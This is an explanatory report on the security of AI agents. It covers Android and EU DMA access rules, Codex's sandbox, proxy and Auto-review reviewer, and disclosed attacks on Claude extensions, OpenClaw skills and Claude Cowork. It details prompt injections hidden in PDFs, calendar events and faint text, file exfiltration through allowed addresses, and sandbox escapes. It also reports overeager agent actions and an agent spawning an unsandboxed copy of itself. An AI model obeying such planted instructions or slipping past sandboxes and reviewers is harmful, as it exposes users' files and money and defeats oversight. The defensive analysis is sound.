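| Contacts | In apps built for Android 17 or later, use the system's contact picker or justify broader access |
| Precise location | In apps built for Android 17 or later, use a one-time location button if the feature needs location only when the user asks |
| List of installed apps | Look only for specific apps, unless the main function needs the full list |

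The rules on contacts and the location button took effect on 28 October 2026.

The rule on files matters most for the invoice. Google tells developers not to request access to all files when the user selects individual files manually. An agent that only pays invoices should therefore have the user pick the PDF, and would then have no access to the tax folder. An agent that organizes the user's whole phone has a better argument for broad access. If Google accepts that argument and the user agrees, the agent can read a tax folder in shared storage even when it is only paying a bill.

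The test is hard to apply to general-purpose agents, since "helps with anything" could justify almost every permission. Google does require permissions to serve existing, advertised features, which at least prevents developers from collecting them for things the agent might do one day.

The rule on text messages is more permissive toward agents than the other rules. An agent that the user has chosen as the phone's default assistant may ask for permission to read them. Many banks send login codes by text, so an agent that could read those codes and also get into the bank account would have much of what it needs to approve its own payment.

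Google enforces these rules through Android and through app review. Android blocks an app from reading contacts or files unless the user grants permission. Google's reviewers check whether the developer should be requesting access, using a declaration and, for the accessibility interface, a demonstration video. Neither check covers what the developer does with the data on its own server.

### What the European Commission ordered

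The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places special duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(7) requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to features that Android controls. The Commission interprets this to mean the same access that Google's own services have.

European interoperability law targets advantages like the one Gemini has on Android. The Commission found that Gemini had almost exclusive use of features such as voice activation and taking actions in other apps. It estimates that about 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device. The think tank Bruegel (2026) adds that most people carry only one phone, so an AI company without full access to that phone cannot serve its owner through another device.

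The European Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026, published draft measures on 27 April (*Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, 2026) and adopted the final decision on 16 July. In these "specification" proceedings, the Commission spells out how a company has to comply. They do not determine whether Google has already broken the law, so the Commission cannot impose a fine through them. The decision is still legally binding (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

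The decision covers 11 features, some of which the table combines. The table draws on the European Commission's explanation of the measures, *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026). Alphabet is Google's parent company.

| Feature | What rival AI services will be able to do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Structured integration, including AppFunctions | Carry out tasks that other apps offer | Yes |
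| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a virtual window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and choose to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions based on the screen, location and other signals | Yes |
| Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
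| Voice activation and the home button | Start when the user says a chosen phrase or holds the button | No |
| On-device models and background work | Run models on the phone, and keep working when the app is not open | No |

Google must provide these features for free, both on its own Android devices and on those of other manufacturers. They must work as well for rivals as for Google, without unnecessary settings or warnings, and Google may not require the user to make the rival agent their default. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features for its own services, rivals must get it at the same time.

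Through AppFunctions, an agent can perform only the tasks that the user and the other app's developer have made available, so a bank doesn't have to offer a payment function. Google, however, has to make certain apps available, including Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Messages. For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent, so agents might still operate a bank's app through the screen if the bank refuses to offer a payment function.

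Google must implement the measures in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own activation phrases at the same time.

### The safeguards that Google may impose

The DMA lets a gatekeeper take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system. For the five features marked "Yes" in the table, the Commission lets Google limit access to agents that meet objective standards of privacy, security and integrity. Google must publish draft standards by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May. From then on it must accept applications, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks. Both Google and independent certifiers will be able to assess agents.

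According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, Google may require an agent to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and its developer to keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and monitor how well the agent resists them. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified agent if it has consistent evidence of practices that can cause serious and immediate harm to users.

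These conditions could address prompt injection directly, unlike Google Play's data rules. But Google will have to define "adequately hardened" by deciding which attacks to test, how many an agent may fail and whether a developer has to repeat the tests after changing the model. A strict standard would protect users better but could also exclude Google's competitors, and the Commission would struggle to tell which purpose it served.

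A Wolters Kluwer analysis criticizes the decision because the five restricted features are the ones agents most need to compete with Gemini, and Google now helps decide who gets them. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission had said that a gatekeeper should not have discretion over which companies benefit from Article 6(7). The analysis suggests that the Commission may see agents as riskier than the products in the Apple case, which included other companies' connected devices, such as headphones. That would be a sensible distinction, since agents can read a user's documents, such as invoices.

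Outsiders can also check less under the final decision than under the April draft. Google has to supply public versions of most of its progress reports only if the Commission asks for them. Several measures that would have required Google to open a particular programming interface now require it to achieve an equivalent result, which other developers will find harder to test.

### Google's objections and the replies

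Google published its main objections on 5 August in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, by Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who head Android's security and privacy work. They argue that an agent with deep access to the phone could become an attacker's main way in through prompt injection. They also say that third parties don't have the same incentives as Google and phone makers to keep devices safe, and that security standards for agents are still at an early stage.

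The danger they describe is real, but it does not depend on who makes the agent. Gemini also reads text from strangers and already operates other apps. Google's stronger point is that it knows how it tested Gemini, whereas under the decision it would have to admit agents it didn't build. Certification is meant to give Google similar assurance about those agents, so the dispute is largely about how strict certification can be.

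Kleidermacher and Liderman identify three weaknesses in certification. They say the decision requires a way for users to bypass it and give powers such as screen automation to any app. Scammers already persuade people to install harmful software and change their settings, and could talk them through the bypass too. The Commission does not mention a bypass by name in its explanation, but states that users will "always be able to explicitly consent" to access for assistants they install. If that consent overrides certification, certification would give the least protection to the people scammers target most.

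Their second complaint is that Google cannot require certification for access to ambient data. They warn of unvetted apps with "continuous, hidden background access" to microphones and screens. The Commission says rivals will get this data under the same conditions of user consent and awareness that apply to Google, which is hard to reconcile with hidden access. Users' awareness will depend largely on how visible Android makes the recording. Even a clear indicator would not show them what an agent does with a recording afterwards.

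They also object that outside certifiers could approve agents without any oversight by Google. Wolters Kluwer's reading of the decision at least partly contradicts this, since it says that Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google might not examine each agent itself, but it would have considerable control over the process.

Twelve security specialists signed Google's post in support of closer consultation with experts. Several work for companies that test or certify products, so they know the subject well but could also gain business from a larger certification program. Apple (2026) had made similar arguments in a May submission to the Commission, warning of "unjustifiable privacy and security risks" in the draft measures. Apple competes with Google but is also subject to Article 6(7), so it has a reason to favor a narrow interpretation.

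Google's other main argument is that the market already works. *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, Google's reply on the day of the decision, says that AI assistants already use Android's capabilities safely, with phone makers helping to vet them. Kleidermacher and Liderman note that tens of millions of people use agents and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day, inside the normal app sandbox.

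Supporters of the decision answer that these apps can't do what Gemini does. A deal with a phone maker helps only a company that can get one, and only on that maker's phones. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that without such orders Gemini and Siri would be the only mobile AI assistants available. It also accuses Google of lobbying to turn a competition issue into one of privacy and security. That accusation mainly concerned a companion order on sharing search data, and it doesn't address the technical warning about prompt injection.

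In its own, more substantial reply, the Commission points to certification, user consent and the EU's privacy and cybersecurity laws, which continue to apply. Google sees a conflict between the DMA, which requires it to open powerful features, and one of those laws, the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to make products secure by default. The two are compatible if the features stay off until a user turns them on for a properly tested agent, but they would be much harder to reconcile if any app could get the same access through a single consent screen.

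Google announced on 29 September that it had appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data, open Android to AI rivals*. An appeal does not by itself suspend a Commission decision, so Google must still prepare its draft certification standards for February unless the court intervenes.

### The invoice on Android

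The table compares Gemini with three kinds of third-party agent, again assuming that the model follows the hidden instruction in the PDF. The last row describes what the Commission's decision should allow from August 2027, if it survives the appeal.

| Agent | Read the tax folder? | Send it out? | Pay without confirmation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Only if the user has shared it, or an app that holds it makes it available to Gemini | Yes, once it has read it | Through an app's payment function, if that app doesn't ask the user. In screen automation, Gemini should alert the user first |
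| Third-party agent from Google Play | Only if the user has picked it, allowed access to all files or linked online storage that holds it | Yes, once it has read it | Only through a payment service that the user has connected to the agent |
| Third-party agent from a website, with accessibility access | Yes, if it can open the folder in another app | Yes | Yes, if it can get into the bank's app |
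| Certified third-party agent in the EU | As for Gemini | Yes, once it has read it | As for Gemini, but any alert before a purchase depends on its developer or on Google's certification standards |

As on the iPhone, a sandboxed agent from the official store is safest for someone who picks only the PDF, but it is also the least useful of the four. If the user has not connected a payment service, the agent can read the amount and the payee, but the user has to make the payment.

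Gemini can do more, and the data it can access depends on which apps the user has connected. It may be unable to access a tax folder stored only on the phone, but it could read one in Google Drive if the user has let it search there. It could then send the contents through a mail or messaging function, and each of those calls would pass Android's checks.

In February's preview, Gemini could not have paid the invoice by operating a bank's app, because Google had limited screen automation to food, groceries and rides. If Google or a rival extends it to banking, the agent could itself press the approval button in the bank's app. The bank would then have to ask for something the agent cannot supply, such as the user's fingerprint.

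## OpenAI Codex: a sandbox supplied by the agent's developer

The developer of an agent decides whether to isolate it on Windows, and on a Mac if the agent is distributed outside Apple's store. OpenAI isolates its coding agent, Codex, in a sandbox that is on by default but that the user can turn off. Programmers use Codex from the command line, a code editor or a desktop app. They describe a change to a program, and Codex edits the files and runs commands to test the result.

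Codex's model runs in OpenAI's cloud, and a program on the user's computer, called the harness, carries out the model's requests. The sandbox applies to the commands that the harness starts. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) presents the sandbox as a way to run commands on the user's own machine within file and network limits that the user controls. Bolin also describes it as one layer of defense on top of the model's training.

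### From the model's request to a running command

Suppose a programmer asks Codex to fix a bug in a web shop, and the model wants to run the shop's tests.

1. The model sends the harness a command, such as `npm test`.
2. The harness applies two settings. The sandbox mode determines what the command can reach, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask.
3. If the command needs no approval, the harness detects the operating system and translates the sandbox mode into that system's own restrictions, as Vaughan (2026), in *Inside the Codex Sandbox*, describes.
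4. The operating system starts the command with reduced rights. Any program that the command starts inherits them, so the tests cannot escape by launching a second program.
5. The harness examines the command's exit code and error messages to see how the run ended.
6. If the sandbox blocked something, such as the download of a missing package, Codex can ask to run the command outside the sandbox. By default, this request goes to the user.

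The last step matters most for security because, once the user approves the command, it can run with all of the user's ordinary access, even if it needed only one download.

### The default file and network limits

By default, commands that Codex runs have no network access. They can read files almost anywhere on the computer but can write only in the workspace, which consists of the folder where the user started Codex and some temporary folders.

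According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, some folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including `.git`, where the version-control program Git keeps its records, and `.codex`, which holds settings for Codex. Git can run scripts stored in `.git`, so without this protection a command in the sandbox could plant a script there for Git to run later, outside the sandbox.

The mode OpenAI recommends also depends on version control. If the user can restore earlier versions of the project, OpenAI suggests letting Codex edit files. Otherwise it suggests a read-only mode, in which Codex needs approval to edit a file or run a command.

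Codex can search the web even though the commands it runs are offline. It normally searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which makes it less likely to read text that an attacker has just posted. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

These defaults protect files from damage much better than they protect secrets. A manipulated Codex cannot overwrite a tax return in the Documents folder but can usually read it. OpenAI accepted this because programmers' tools need to load files from many parts of a computer to work.

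Users can set narrower limits. One sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets commands read only the user's chosen project folders and the system files that common tools need. Within those folders, it blocks access to files ending in `.env`, where programmers often keep passwords.

Users can also remove the limits altogether with the `danger-full-access` mode, unless their company's administrators disable it. OpenAI disables it for its own staff, who can choose only the read-only mode or the one that allows writing in the workspace.

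### The network proxy

A programmer who needs Codex to download packages can turn on network access for its commands. By default, the commands can then reach the whole internet. To limit them to certain sites, the programmer also has to turn on the network proxy, which checks each destination against a list.

This example adapts OpenAI's samples for an agent that needs one payment service:

```
sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"

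[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "payments.example.com" = "allow" }
```

The first line keeps the normal limits on writing. The next setting gives commands network access, and the last two send that traffic through the proxy and allow one site. The proxy has no effect if `network_access` is off. If the user turns the proxy on but lists no sites, commands cannot reach any.

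A rule that denies a site overrides one that allows it. The proxy also stops commands from reaching addresses on the user's computer and local network, such as an office file server's, unless the user makes an exception.

An attacker may try to get around this with DNS rebinding, in which an allowed domain name starts pointing to a private address. Codex looks up each name first and blocks those that lead to private addresses. OpenAI says this reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

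The proxy checks where data goes, but if the user allows a site where anyone can open an account and store files, a manipulated agent could upload the tax folder to an attacker's account there.

### Mac, Linux and Windows

Codex applies roughly the same policy on each system, but the systems offer different tools for enforcing it.

On a Mac, Codex uses Seatbelt, a mechanism built into macOS for restricting programs. According to *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex generates a set of rules when it runs a command and uses Apple's `sandbox-exec` tool to start the command under them. This needs no setup. The main drawback is that there is little official guidance on how the tool behaves, and Willison called it "grossly under-documented" in April 2025.

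On Linux, Codex uses Bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own view of the computer. In this view, the whole disk is read-only except for a writable workspace. When network access is off, Bubblewrap also gives the command a separate network environment with no outside connection. Codex adds seccomp, a Linux kernel feature that filters the requests a program may make to the kernel. An older version of the sandbox used Landlock, another kernel feature, which restricts file access.

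Bubblewrap depends on kernel features that some Linux systems restrict, and Codex warns the user at startup if those features are unavailable. The sandbox may also fail inside Docker, a tool for running programs in containers. In that case, OpenAI advises users to rely on Docker for isolation and to run Codex inside the container with full access.

Windows took the most work. When David Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or give Codex full access. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains why the team rejected three tools that Windows already had:

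- **AppContainer** suits apps that know in advance what they need. Codex runs whatever tools the task calls for, so the team judged it too narrow, although Microsoft has since based the default container in MXC on it.
- **Windows Sandbox** is a separate virtual machine, but Codex has to work on the user's real project with the user's installed tools. Home editions of Windows also lack it.
- **Integrity levels** stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. To use them, Codex would have had to mark the project as less trusted, which would have let every other program at that level change it too.

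The team built its own sandbox instead. It created an identity for the sandbox and added it to the access lists of the folders where Codex may write. Codex then starts each command with a restricted token, which is a record of the command's rights. Under this token, Windows allows a write only if both the account running the command and the sandbox's identity have permission.

This worked for files but not for the network. The first version set variables that directed programs' traffic to a dead address. Many common tools used these settings, but any program could ignore them and connect directly. Wiesen says this version was not designed to withstand hostile code.

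Windows Firewall could block the traffic properly, but it could not single out Codex's commands because they ran in the user's own account. A rule against Python, for example, would also have blocked the user's other Python programs. The team therefore created two extra Windows accounts, one for commands with network access and one for commands without it, and configured the firewall to block network traffic from the second. InfoQ (2026) reported on this redesign in June.

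Microsoft's agent workspace also uses a separate account, but does so to keep the agent out of the user's files. Codex needs one only so that the firewall can identify its commands. During setup, Codex gives the new accounts permission to read the user's profile folder, which removes the protection a separate account would normally provide.

| System | What limits writing | What blocks the network | Main limitation |
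|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | Seatbelt rules | Seatbelt rules | Apple documents the tool poorly |
| Linux | A read-only view of the disk, with a writable workspace | A separate network environment and seccomp | May not work inside containers or on systems that restrict the necessary kernel features |
| Windows, current design | Restricted token and file access lists | Windows Firewall | Needs an administrator's approval during setup |
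| Windows, first design | Restricted token and file access lists | Settings that programs can ignore | Does not reliably block the network |

OpenAI's documentation still lists the first Windows design as an option. Someone who cannot get an administrator's approval at work might choose it, but their Codex sandbox would then provide a much weaker guarantee against exfiltration than a colleague's on a Mac.

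### What the sandbox does not confine

The sandbox restricts commands, but an agent has other ways to act and other things worth stealing.

| Part | Does the command sandbox confine it? | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands, and the programs they start | Yes | Approval requests |
| The harness | No, because it runs with the user's own rights | Its own code |
| Connected tools, such as a mail service | Not by default, it appears | Approval requests for some actions |
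| Passwords and keys stored in files | Commands can read most of them | The block on network access, and any files the user has made unreadable |

The harness has to run outside the sandbox because it starts the sandbox and contacts the model. This is safe only if the model cannot make the harness do something the sandbox would forbid.

Connected tools are a larger gap. Codex can ask for approval when a tool labels an action as having side effects, and it always asks when the label says the action is destructive, but both checks depend on the tool's own labels. A badly labeled mail tool might send a message without Codex asking the user. Bolin gives an example of using a separate command to run an MCP server inside the Codex sandbox, which suggests that Codex does not do this automatically.

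An offline command cannot send a stolen password or key directly to an attacker, but it can print it, and the harness passes the output to the model in OpenAI's cloud. A manipulated model could then send the password or key in a message through a connected tool, or write it into a project file that the programmer later publishes.

OpenAI handles keys more strictly in the cloud version of Codex, which runs on the company's computers. It makes the user's keys available only during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts work.

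Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code has similar limits but is off by default. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, it lets commands read most of the computer, including files of login keys, and write mainly in the project folder. It always sends network traffic through a proxy, whose list of allowed sites starts empty. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so local MCP servers and Claude's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it. A user who blocks commands from reading the tax folder therefore has to block the file tool separately. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL, the Linux environment. Turning it on may not reduce permission prompts, because sandboxed commands still go through the usual approval process unless the user also chooses a mode that can run them without asking.

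### Putting the sandbox outside the agent

Codex and Claude Code each come with their own sandbox, so a user who switches agents has to learn a new set of limits and exceptions. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) proposes separating the sandbox from the agent. The agent still runs on the user's computer but sends its commands to an independent sandbox, which runs them in Linux and returns the results.

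Willison released three prototypes in November 2026. One emulates a PC inside Node.js, which runs JavaScript. Another uses Apple's container software, and the third uses Quicksand, a Microsoft project, with the QEMU virtual machine. All three accept commands in the same format, so each works with Claude Code, Codex and a smaller agent called Pi.

The commands can see only the folders that the user shares, a much stricter limit than Codex's default. They have no network access unless the user allows particular sites through a proxy. The agent must also stop using its own tools on the real computer, or it could bypass the sandbox. Willison's instructions for Pi include turning off its built-in tools for this reason.

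The proxy can also hide passwords and keys from the agent. The agent sends its request to an online service without the key, and the proxy adds the key on the way out. A prompt injection then cannot make the agent reveal the key, because the agent never has it. But the agent can still use the service. If the proxy adds a key for a payment service, a manipulated agent could pay a thief without knowing the key. Hardy's compiler similarly used its own legitimate permission to overwrite the billing file.

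Willison considered putting the whole agent inside the sandbox, as some other products do, but wanted to prevent it from modifying itself or its surroundings. Keeping the agent outside also makes the boundary easier to inspect. However, the user has to trust the agent's own program, which still runs with the user's access.

The main objection in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution* (O'Shei, 2026) is that real software often needs a database on the programmer's computer or a service on the company's network. If the sandbox blocks these, the tests fail, and the programmer may keep adding exceptions until little isolation remains. A Linux sandbox also cannot run tools that work only on Windows or a Mac, so someone building a Mac app would face the same pressure to add exceptions.

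This objection applies to any strict sandbox, including a narrow profile in Codex. It is a reason to make it easy to share a single folder or service, so that users do not respond to a failed test by sharing everything.

### Approval fatigue

Developers could avoid most of these technical choices by having the user approve each action, but people who see many similar requests tend to approve them without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Gomes and McPeak make this point about Cursor, another coding agent, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, and Willison calls manual approval of every action "a terrible way to work".

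Some of OpenAI's own staff have worked around Codex's approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users had told Codex to allow every command beginning with "python". Python can run almost any program, so this rule removes most of the protection. One user had allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

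OpenAI's *Sandbox* argues that a sandbox reduces approval fatigue because Codex can do routine work without asking. Figures from Trębacz and colleagues support this. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720, about one in 14, would have interrupted the user. Before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, cautious users there had to approve nearly every command.

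That is a large reduction, but 720 requests are still too many for most people to study. Almost all of them were harmless, which encourages users to approve without looking. The snapshot does not measure how carefully users read the remaining requests.

OpenAI also offers Auto-review, an optional mode in which a second model judges requests to leave the sandbox. In the snapshot, it approved 713 of the 720 requests and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the rejected cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. OpenAI says sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

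Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on artificial examples of dangerous requests:

| Kind of request | Share that the reviewer blocked |
|---|---|
| Prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injections of all kinds, including attempts to delete or alter data | 90.2% |
| Overeager actions with no attacker involved, such as weakening security settings | 90.3% |

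The team says many of the additional misses in the broader injection test were not serious enough to block. But that test used prepared examples. In separate attacks by people and automated systems, OpenAI found that the reviewer approved some commands it should have stopped, and the company says Auto-review is not a guarantee.

The reviewer also never sees an action that stays inside the sandbox. The default settings allow Codex to read the tax folder, so nobody reviews that step. The reviewer can intervene only when Codex tries to send the contents out by a route that needs approval.

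Auto-review can therefore spare the user much routine clicking, but it again relies on a model's judgment. Willison values a sandbox because its limits hold even when the model is wrong, and he argues that this matters more for cheaper models, which are easier to trick.

### The invoice in Codex

OpenAI built Codex for programming, but a user could also ask it to pay a bill. The table covers the case where the model follows the hidden instruction in the PDF and the sandbox has no flaw the attacker can exploit. The last row shows an external sandbox for comparison.

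| Settings | Read the tax folder? | Send it out? | Pay without confirmation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex defaults | Yes, in most locations | Not with a command, unless the user approves it. A connected tool might send it | Not with a command, unless the user approves it. A connected payment tool might pay if its label doesn't trigger a request |
| Network access on, proxy off | Yes, in most locations | Yes | Yes, if a command can use a saved login for a payment service |
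| Full access, with no sandbox or approvals | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can use a signed-in payment session |
| External sandbox that holds only the invoice | No | It has only the invoice to send | Yes, if the user has allowed a payment service and given the proxy its key |

macOS's own prompts for folder access still apply in every row of the table, so the user may have to give Codex access to Documents before it can read a tax folder there.

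By default, the block on network access is the tax folder's main protection. But Codex cannot pay online with that block in place, so it has to ask for an exception. The user may see a request to run a script the model has just written, without a clear description of the payee or the amount. If the user approves it, the script can run outside the sandbox, where it could pay the bill and upload the tax folder in the same run.

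A careful user could avoid this by having Codex extract the payee and amount while offline, then paying by hand. With full access, Codex would not have to stop. OpenAI trains the model to follow its safety rules in that mode too, but this offers little protection if the model has already followed the instructions in the invoice.

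## Attacks disclosed in shipped desktop agents

During 2025 and 2026, researchers and AI companies disclosed security failures in several desktop agents already in use. In some cases, the agent ran without a sandbox. In others, the sandbox worked as designed but allowed enough access to do harm. In the rest, the sandbox itself had a flaw.

| Case | Date | Kind of failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
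| Claude's desktop extensions | February 2026 | No sandbox | Researchers' demonstration |
| Malicious skills for OpenClaw | From February 2026 | No sandbox by default | Attacks aimed at real users |
| File theft through Claude Cowork | January 2026 | Permitted access was enough | Researchers' demonstration |
| Files written by four coding agents | July 2026 | Permitted access was enough, in most cases | Researchers' demonstrations |
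| Codex's writable folder | September 2025 | Flaw in the sandbox | Security advisory |
| Claude Cowork's virtual machine | July 2026 | Flaw in the sandbox | Researchers' demonstration |

Criminals created the OpenClaw skills. The other attacks were demonstrations by researchers, each of which shows that an attack was possible on one version of a product under conditions the researchers chose.

### Claude's desktop extensions

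Anthropic's Claude Desktop app accepts extensions, which are MCP servers that users install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. One may read a calendar, while another may run commands on the computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* reported in February 2026 that these extensions run without a sandbox. They can read the user's files, use stored passwords and change system settings.

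LayerX, a browser security company, demonstrated an attack on Claude through a calendar event. The user asked Claude to check the latest events in Google Calendar and "take care of it". One event contained an instruction to fetch and run code. Claude passed the instruction to an extension that could run commands, and the code ran without the user's confirmation. The instruction was not hidden, but the attack worked without the user opening the event.

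LayerX counted 50 affected extensions with more than 10,000 active users and gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The user count is an estimate of how many people were exposed, not how many were attacked.

Anthropic declined to fix the problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company said the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", because users choose which extensions to install and what to let them do. Anthropic added that the attack works only on someone who has installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts.

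If so, LayerX's "zero-click" attack works only when the user has already turned off a safeguard. But a user who lets a tool run commands without asking probably means to allow their own commands, not those of anyone who can add an event to their calendar. As with the compiler in Hardy's story, the program has real authority and a stranger can direct it.

LayerX argues that calendar data should never reach a tool that runs commands unless the user has agreed at least once. That rule would have stopped the demonstration, but it is hard to enforce. Once the model has read the event, ordinary software can't tell whether a command came from the user's request or from the event. It could ask the user to approve every later command, but that would bring back approval fatigue. A sandbox around the command tool would be simpler. Claude might still run the attacker's code, but the code could reach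 only what the user had shared with that tool.

Company administrators can now switch off desktop extensions on the computers they manage, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. This protects employees by removing the feature, so it doesn't help home users who want to keep using extensions.

### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that users extend with "skills" from a marketplace called ClawHub. Skills are packages of written instructions, and some include code. OpenClaw's documentation states that sandboxing is off by default and that commands run on the computer without prompting the user. Its security pages call this default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", because the product assumes one trusted operator. That assumption does not cover the people who write skills, who are strangers to the operator.

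In early February 2026, the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones (about 12%), of which 335 seemed to come from a single campaign. By 16 February it had found 824 among more than 10,700 skills (about 8%). Bitdefender, another security company, had put the malicious share at about 17% of the skills it analyzed in the first few weeks. None of these figures shows how many people installed a malicious skill.

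Most of the skills in the campaign looked like useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or video summarizers. Their instructions required the user to first install a "prerequisite", which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and files from common folders, including Documents, so it could take a tax folder kept there. A skill outside the campaign, disguised as a weather tool, read the agent's settings file and sent the contents to an external website.

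Sometimes the user installed the prerequisite by hand, and sometimes the agent installed it. A sandbox around the agent could contain a program that the agent started, but not one that the user started separately. When the user installs the prerequisite, the attack is a conventional trojan that uses an agent's add-on to persuade the user to install it.

ClawHub began screening skills with its own scanner and with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. It removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, then studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two used a fake prerequisite to deliver password-stealing malware. Another contained 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and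 banned the accounts behind them. In June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help with screening.

The other two skills needed no malware. One offered financial advice but told the agent to recommend products through the publisher's paid referral links, which the publisher could change at any time. The second had agents pool cryptocurrency for the launch of a new token, which the skill's operator bought first at the lowest price. A sandbox that let the agent browse the web and use a cryptocurrency wallet would not have stopped either scheme.

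These attacks were real, but neither Koi nor Unit 42 reports how many victims there were. Unit 42 found that servers from the early campaigns were still in use more than three months after the first reports, which suggests the attackers still thought them worth running. Both teams work for companies that sell protection against malicious skills, and they are not fully independent of each other, since Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, lists a Koi product among its own.

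### File theft through Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Its first version ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The agent was supposed to have access only to folders the user connected, and the virtual machine's network filter blocked almost every internet address. Two days after the release in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated that files could be stolen without bypassing either restriction.

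The user in the demonstration connected a folder of confidential property files, then uploaded a document that appeared to explain how to analyze them. The document also contained a prompt injection in text too small and pale to notice. When the user asked for the analysis, Claude followed the hidden instruction and sent the attacker a loan document from the folder that contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. Cowork did not ask the user to approve sending the file.

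Claude sent the file to the address of Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use the company's models. The filter allowed this address because Cowork needed it to work. But many Anthropic customers share the address, and the attacker was one of them. The hidden text supplied a key to the attacker's account, so Claude sent the file to that account.

The filter checked the destination but not whose account would receive the data. Codex's proxy has the same weakness. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, therefore recommends treating each entry on an allowlist (a list of permitted addresses) as a "capability grant", because allowing an address also allows everything that a program can do there.

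Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly" but also says its own network filter failed. Both statements are fair, because the filter enforced its rule but the rule was too broad. Cowork needed to reach only its own session at that address, not every account Anthropic hosts.

Anthropic was slow to respond at first. PromptArmor says that the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude's chat product, and that Anthropic acknowledged it but didn't fix it. When Cowork came out, Anthropic warned users to look for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Willison thought this was unfair to non-programmers. After PromptArmor published, Anthropic said it would update the virtual machine (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*).

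The fix was a second filter, which accepts a request to Anthropic's API only if it carries the token issued to that virtual machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. The filter has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program.

A more resistant model would not have reliably prevented the attack. PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, but in another test it got Claude Opus 4.5, which was known to resist injections better, to leak customer records by the same route.

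Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a cloud agent, had a related weakness. It could email the user's own inbox without approval. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) explains that these messages could include images hosted elsewhere. When the user opened a message, their mail viewer loaded the images, which could pass information to an attacker, including links for downloading the user's files. The information could leak this way even though the agent emailed only a permitted recipient.

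### Harmful files that a trusted program runs later

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes ways out of the sandboxes of four coding agents: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent could get out without breaking the sandbox. It wrote a file where it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file, loaded it or treated it as safe.

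Codex guards against one case of this by making Git's records read-only. But a programmer's computer has many tools that read a project's files automatically, and a sandbox's developer has to think of all of them. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Vaughan, 2026) counts seven separate problems in the research: three in Cursor, two in Antigravity, and one each in Codex and Gemini CLI.

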